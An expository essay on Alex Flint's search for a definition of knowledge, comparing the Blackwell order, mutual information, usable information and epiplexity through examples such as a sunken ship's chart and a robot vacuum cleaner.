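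The oddity is harder to dismiss when the aim is to measure how much knowledge two sources have in common. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, defines shared information as the most information that a source can carry if all the given sources dominate it. By this measure, the two sensors share 0.31 bits about f(S), because they are equivalent sources about burglars, but they share no information about S, even though S includes whether there is a burglar. This is because any garbling of the erratic sensor must respond identically to states 0 and 1, and a garbling of the motion sensor can do that only if its output does not depend on the reading.

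Even the slightest difference in how X2 responds to states 0 and 1 would make the shared information about S drop from 0.31 bits to zero. Kolchinsky remedies this by letting the shared signal carry a limited number of bits about which source it came from. The shared information then varies continuously with the probabilities.

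## Whether usefulness for every goal separates knowledge from stored data

Flint used Blackwell's decision problems to make the phrase "a variety of goals" precise. He conjectured that an agent gains knowledge by keeping some information and discarding the rest, so that what remains is useful for as many goals as possible.

Building a model from data by a fixed procedure adds no information to the data, so Flint asked why people don't just keep the data and build a new model for each decision. That would be inefficient, but he doubted that this was the only reason. People and machines have limited physical size, so they can't store everything they observe, even if they would have time to go through it later. They have to choose what to keep. Choosing well takes computation, because some bits matter more to their goals than others, and the valuable bits should go where they are least likely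 to be lost. Flint concluded that when evidence is abundant, processing it well can matter more than finding the most informative source.

Swapping the inputs of the paper's channel illustrates the point about safe places. The swap moved the channel's errors to the state where they reduce utility half as much, which raised expected utility from 1.4 to 1.45. But for someone with the opposite stakes, the same swap lowers it from 1.45 to 1.4. As Rauh and colleagues note, neither channel is a garbling of the other. The swap serves one goal better at the expense of another, and Flint's conjecture requires more than that.

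In the example, let κ be the channel from the world to an agent's observation, λ the computation the agent performs, and ν an unreliable memory. The channel from the world to what the agent remembers is then νλκ. A better λ can raise expected utility because the noise in ν comes after it. But νλκ is a garbling of κ for any λ, so no computation can make the memory more useful to an ideal user than the original observation.

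### The ship, the recorder and the vacuum cleaner

Flint did not apply the Blackwell order to the cases that had defeated his earlier definitions, but the verdicts follow from Blackwell's theorem.

The Blackwell order handles the sunken ship example well. Let S be the shape of the coast. A blank sheet looks the same whatever the coast is like, so even a rough chart strictly dominates it. As long as the crew adds to the chart without erasing anything, each version dominates the one before, since anyone with the later version could recover the earlier one by covering up the additions. The ranking depends only on what somebody could do with the chart, so knowledge accumulates on board even though the ship sinks before anyone uses the chart.

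If a computer builds a model only from a data recorder's recording, the model is a garbling of that recording. The recording therefore ranks at or above the model for every S and every goal.

The order therefore fails in the robot vacuum cleaner example, just as mutual information did. Replacing the video of the household with a model of human psychology never counts as a gain, and neither does keeping both, because the machine could have computed the model from the video at any time. Adding goals does not help, because Blackwell's ideal user can already do anything with the video that she could do with the model.

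The Blackwell order can't account for what people learn by doing calculations. The commenter duck_master mentioned waking up with no idea what 384,384 × 20,201 was, then learning from a calculator that it is 7,764,941,184. The product is the same in every state of the world, so no channel can carry information about it.

### Room for one bit

Flint could reply that a real vacuum cleaner has limited memory, so the fair comparison is between things that fit in that memory. Suppose a machine observes two independent fair bits but can store only one. Later it has to guess either the first bit or the second, and a correct guess is worth 1.

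| What the machine stores | Value when guessing the first bit | Value when guessing the second bit | Information about the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| The second bit | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 bits |

None of these choices dominates another. Storing a definite bit sorts the four possible pairs into two groups, and one sorting dominates another only if it makes all the same distinctions. There are seven possible sortings, and each misses some distinction that any other makes. The order rules out storing the same value every time, but it can't help the machine choose among the seven.

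The machine needs weights on its goals to choose what to store. If w is the probability that it will have to guess the first bit rather than the second, storing the first bit is worth 0.5 + 0.5w and storing the second is worth 1 − 0.5w, so it should store whichever it is more likely to need. Storing whether both bits are 1 is worth 0.75 whatever w is. This option carries the least information of the three and never beats the better of the other two on average, but it has the best worst case. "Useful across the widest range of goals" could mean either a high average or a good worst case, and Flint did not say which he meant.

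*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) has the same problem when it uses the Blackwell order to represent how well someone understands a choice. A change in what a person notices may help with her current decision but hurt in another that depends on different states.

Limited memory explains why agents build models. But on this account, whether the vacuum cleaner counts as having knowledge would depend on the size of its disk, since a machine with room for all its video would still rank at or above one that had distilled the video into a model.

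### Information that is useful to someone

The commenter who had dismissed the coarse-graining paradox also objected more broadly that, for any piece of information, one can construct a utility function that makes it useful, so bringing in decisions does not separate relevant from irrelevant information.

Suppose that two states of human affairs are equally likely, and that a certain mark on a rock is slightly more likely in the first than in the second. Suppose also that a bet wins 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second. The bet's expected value is zero for someone who cannot see the rock, but someone who accepts it only when the mark is there has an expected gain of half the difference between the mark's two probabilities. The rock therefore strictly dominates an object that carries no information, just as the chart dominates the blank sheet.

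The commenter suggested two fixes, counting fewer utility functions or limiting computation, but would have preferred to apply them to Shannon's measure rather than Blackwell's order.

Another reader, Chris_Leong, doubted that knowledge independent of goals would have a neat definition, because a fact's importance varies so much with context and purpose. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe.

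Chris_Leong proposed starting from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Flint replied that a random string and a description of the laws of physics would both score highly, but that only the description gives its reader power over the world. He wrote that he was most interested in what makes this difference. The same question is worth asking of both repairs, since a rule that merely favours some goals may not answer it.

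### Counting fewer goals

Börgers proves that when there are two states, restricting goals to a single family of bets leaves the Blackwell order unchanged. Each bet has a threshold t between 0 and 1. Accepting it pays t in state 0 and loses 1 − t in state 1, and declining pays nothing, so a person should accept when she thinks the probability of state 1 is below t. The value of any other decision problem is a sum of scaled values of such bets, plus a constant. A source that is at least as good as another for all of these bets is therefore at least as good for every decision problem.

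The same bets show how close Shannon's measure already is to a weighting of goals. QuantEcon notes that one source dominates another exactly when it reduces expected uncertainty at least as much on every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is one such measure. With two states, writing entropy in terms of Börgers's bets gives

I(S;X) = (1/ln 2) ∫ G(t) / [t(1 − t)] dt,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and G(t) is the amount that seeing X adds to expected utility in the bet with threshold t. Mutual information is thus a weighted total of gains across goals, with the heaviest weights on the most lopsided bets. This supports the commenter's preference for repairing Shannon's measure. Anyone who puts weights on goals to settle the cases that Blackwell's order leaves open will end up with a number of the same general kind.

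Other restrictions do change the ranking. With even prior odds, the channel that errs 10% of the time is better than the channel that leaves 30% blank for thresholds between 1/3 and 2/3, and worse outside that range. It therefore ranks higher if the only goals that count are those where the worse mistake is less than twice as bad as the other.

Dropping goals to rank more pairs of sources always breaks the equivalence that Blackwell's theorem establishes. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) generalizes the theorem by finding every ranking of sources that has two equivalent descriptions, one in terms of value to users and the other in terms of what information would turn one source into the other. A ranking has both descriptions only if its set of goals is closed under choice, meaning that whenever the set contains two decision problems, it also contains the problem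 of seeing the signal and then picking which of the two to face. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the set must include bets she has no choice about, and since choosing among such bets is enough to construct every decision problem, the set must contain them all. A ranking based on fewer goals still describes what is useful for those goals, but it no longer corresponds to a relation such as garbling between the sources themselves.

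Selecting or weighting goals does not help in the vacuum cleaner example. The video is at least as useful as the model for each goal taken separately, so under any selection and weighting of goals, the model can at best tie with it. Ranking the model above the video requires a different assumption about who is using them.

### Limiting what the user can work out

Blackwell's ranking depends heavily on the user updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, considers people whose beliefs distort the Bayesian probabilities in a fixed way. Bayes' rule is the only rule of this type under which a dominant source is never worse and a strictly dominant source is sometimes better.

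In one of Whitmeyer's examples, states 0 and 1 start out equally likely. An offer pays 20 in state 1 and loses 30 in state 0, so it is worth accepting when state 1 is more than 60% likely. A coarse source puts the probability of state 1 at 0 a third of the time and at 75% otherwise. A finer source splits the 75% into 62.5% and 87.5%, equally often. Suppose a cautious person moves only halfway from her prior to the correct probability. With the coarse source, a result of 75% moves her to 62.5%, so she accepts, and her expected gain is 5 overall. With the finer source, a result of 62.5% moves her only to 56.25%, so she wrongly declines, and her expected gain falls to about 4.58. Someone who used Bayes' rule would have an expected gain of 5 from either source.

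A garbling can therefore be more useful than its source, as the vacuum cleaner case requires. But Whitmeyer's user misjudges probabilities, whereas the difficulty with the video is that extracting information from it takes work. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) reviews two ways to represent a user's limited ability to do such work. One subtracts a penalty for computation from her payoff, and the other restricts her to a machine with a fixed number of memory states. Under the first, a model is worth more than a recording whenever the reduction in the penalty outweighs the loss of detail.

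In a discussion with Flint two months before he reviewed the paper, a reader called Lorenzo proposed measuring the knowledge in a region by how many yes-or-no questions about a subject a newcomer with access to the region could answer confidently within a set amount of effort. A rock would then contain little knowledge, because it is so hard to decipher.

Flint thought the limit on effort was exactly right. He compared a chemistry textbook, the journal papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the apparatus and materials that could produce the data. Each lets a person answer more questions than the one before, but with more effort. If each is derived only from the next, the Blackwell order puts the textbook at or below all the others, although a chemist with little time would consult it first. Flint added that the questions must also be of the right kind. A person with the apparatus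 can easily find out how much a particular flask weighs, but someone with a goal is more likely to ask which reactions will produce a certain molecule. He asked Lorenzo how to define both effort and usefulness, so he still needed some account of goals.

The length of a program is a poor measure of effort, because a short program may take a very long time to run. Chloe Thompson, another reader, suggested measuring how much shorter the shortest program that outputs a fact becomes when it has access to a region, but she soon withdrew the idea for this reason.

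A more promising definition was already available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set V of the predictors that a user is able to run. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest expected surprise about Y that any of these predictors can achieve without evidence, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest they can achieve after seeing X, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. The usable information is

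I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but when V is limited, computation can create usable information. An encrypted message and its decrypted text may have the same mutual information with an opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing until somebody decrypts the message.

A recording can contain less usable information than an answer computed from it. Suppose a recording consists of two independent fair bits, and the fact of interest, Y, is whether they differ. If a user's predictors can each look at only one stored bit, the recording contains no usable information about Y. If the machine computes whether the bits differ and stores the answer, the answer contains one bit of usable information about Y. The recording still dominates the answer in the Blackwell order, because the answer is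 a garbling of the recording.

This seems the best of the repairs for Flint's purpose, and it fits the commenter's advice because it modifies Shannon's measure. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies it to neural networks, where a representation may contain much information in a form that the next stage cannot use. The result depends on which predictors are in V, which is reasonable when the question is what a machine could act on. If a vacuum cleaner could derive human psychology from its video in a few seconds, the video should worry its owner almost as much as a finished model of human psychology would. The definition also requires someone to specify Y, so it can detect knowledge of human psychology only if the investigator thinks to ask about it.

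More recent work tries to do without a chosen Y. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Among the programs P that run within a time limit, find the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data X with its help. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits count as randomness. A random string has almost no epiplexity, because no program does much better than treating every string as equally likely. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator, which only looks random to an observer with limited time.

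This partly answers Flint's question about random strings and the laws of physics. It also allows for learning by calculation. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. The game rules and training algorithm have short descriptions, so by classical measures AlphaZero learned next to nothing. Similarly, an observer of the Game of Life who lacks the computing power to simulate every cell has reason to learn about the larger patterns that move across the grid.

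But epiplexity is a property of data for a given observer, so video of a household could have high epiplexity even if the vacuum cleaner had learned nothing from it. Epiplexity also does not depend on whether the structure helps with any particular task, so an elaborate but useless pattern would score as high as a theory of chemistry. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to structure held inside an agent, but defines the ideal version of the measure as the mutual information between the agent's state and a chosen feature of the environment. Under that definition, a complete recording would again score at least as high as any model computed from it.

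Flint did not attempt either repair in his post. He conceded that he still did not know what knowledge looks like at the level of physics, and that he had no good account of its role in agents that are part of the world they act on. He also could not tell whether his robot vacuum cleaner was coming to understand human psychology or only recording data.
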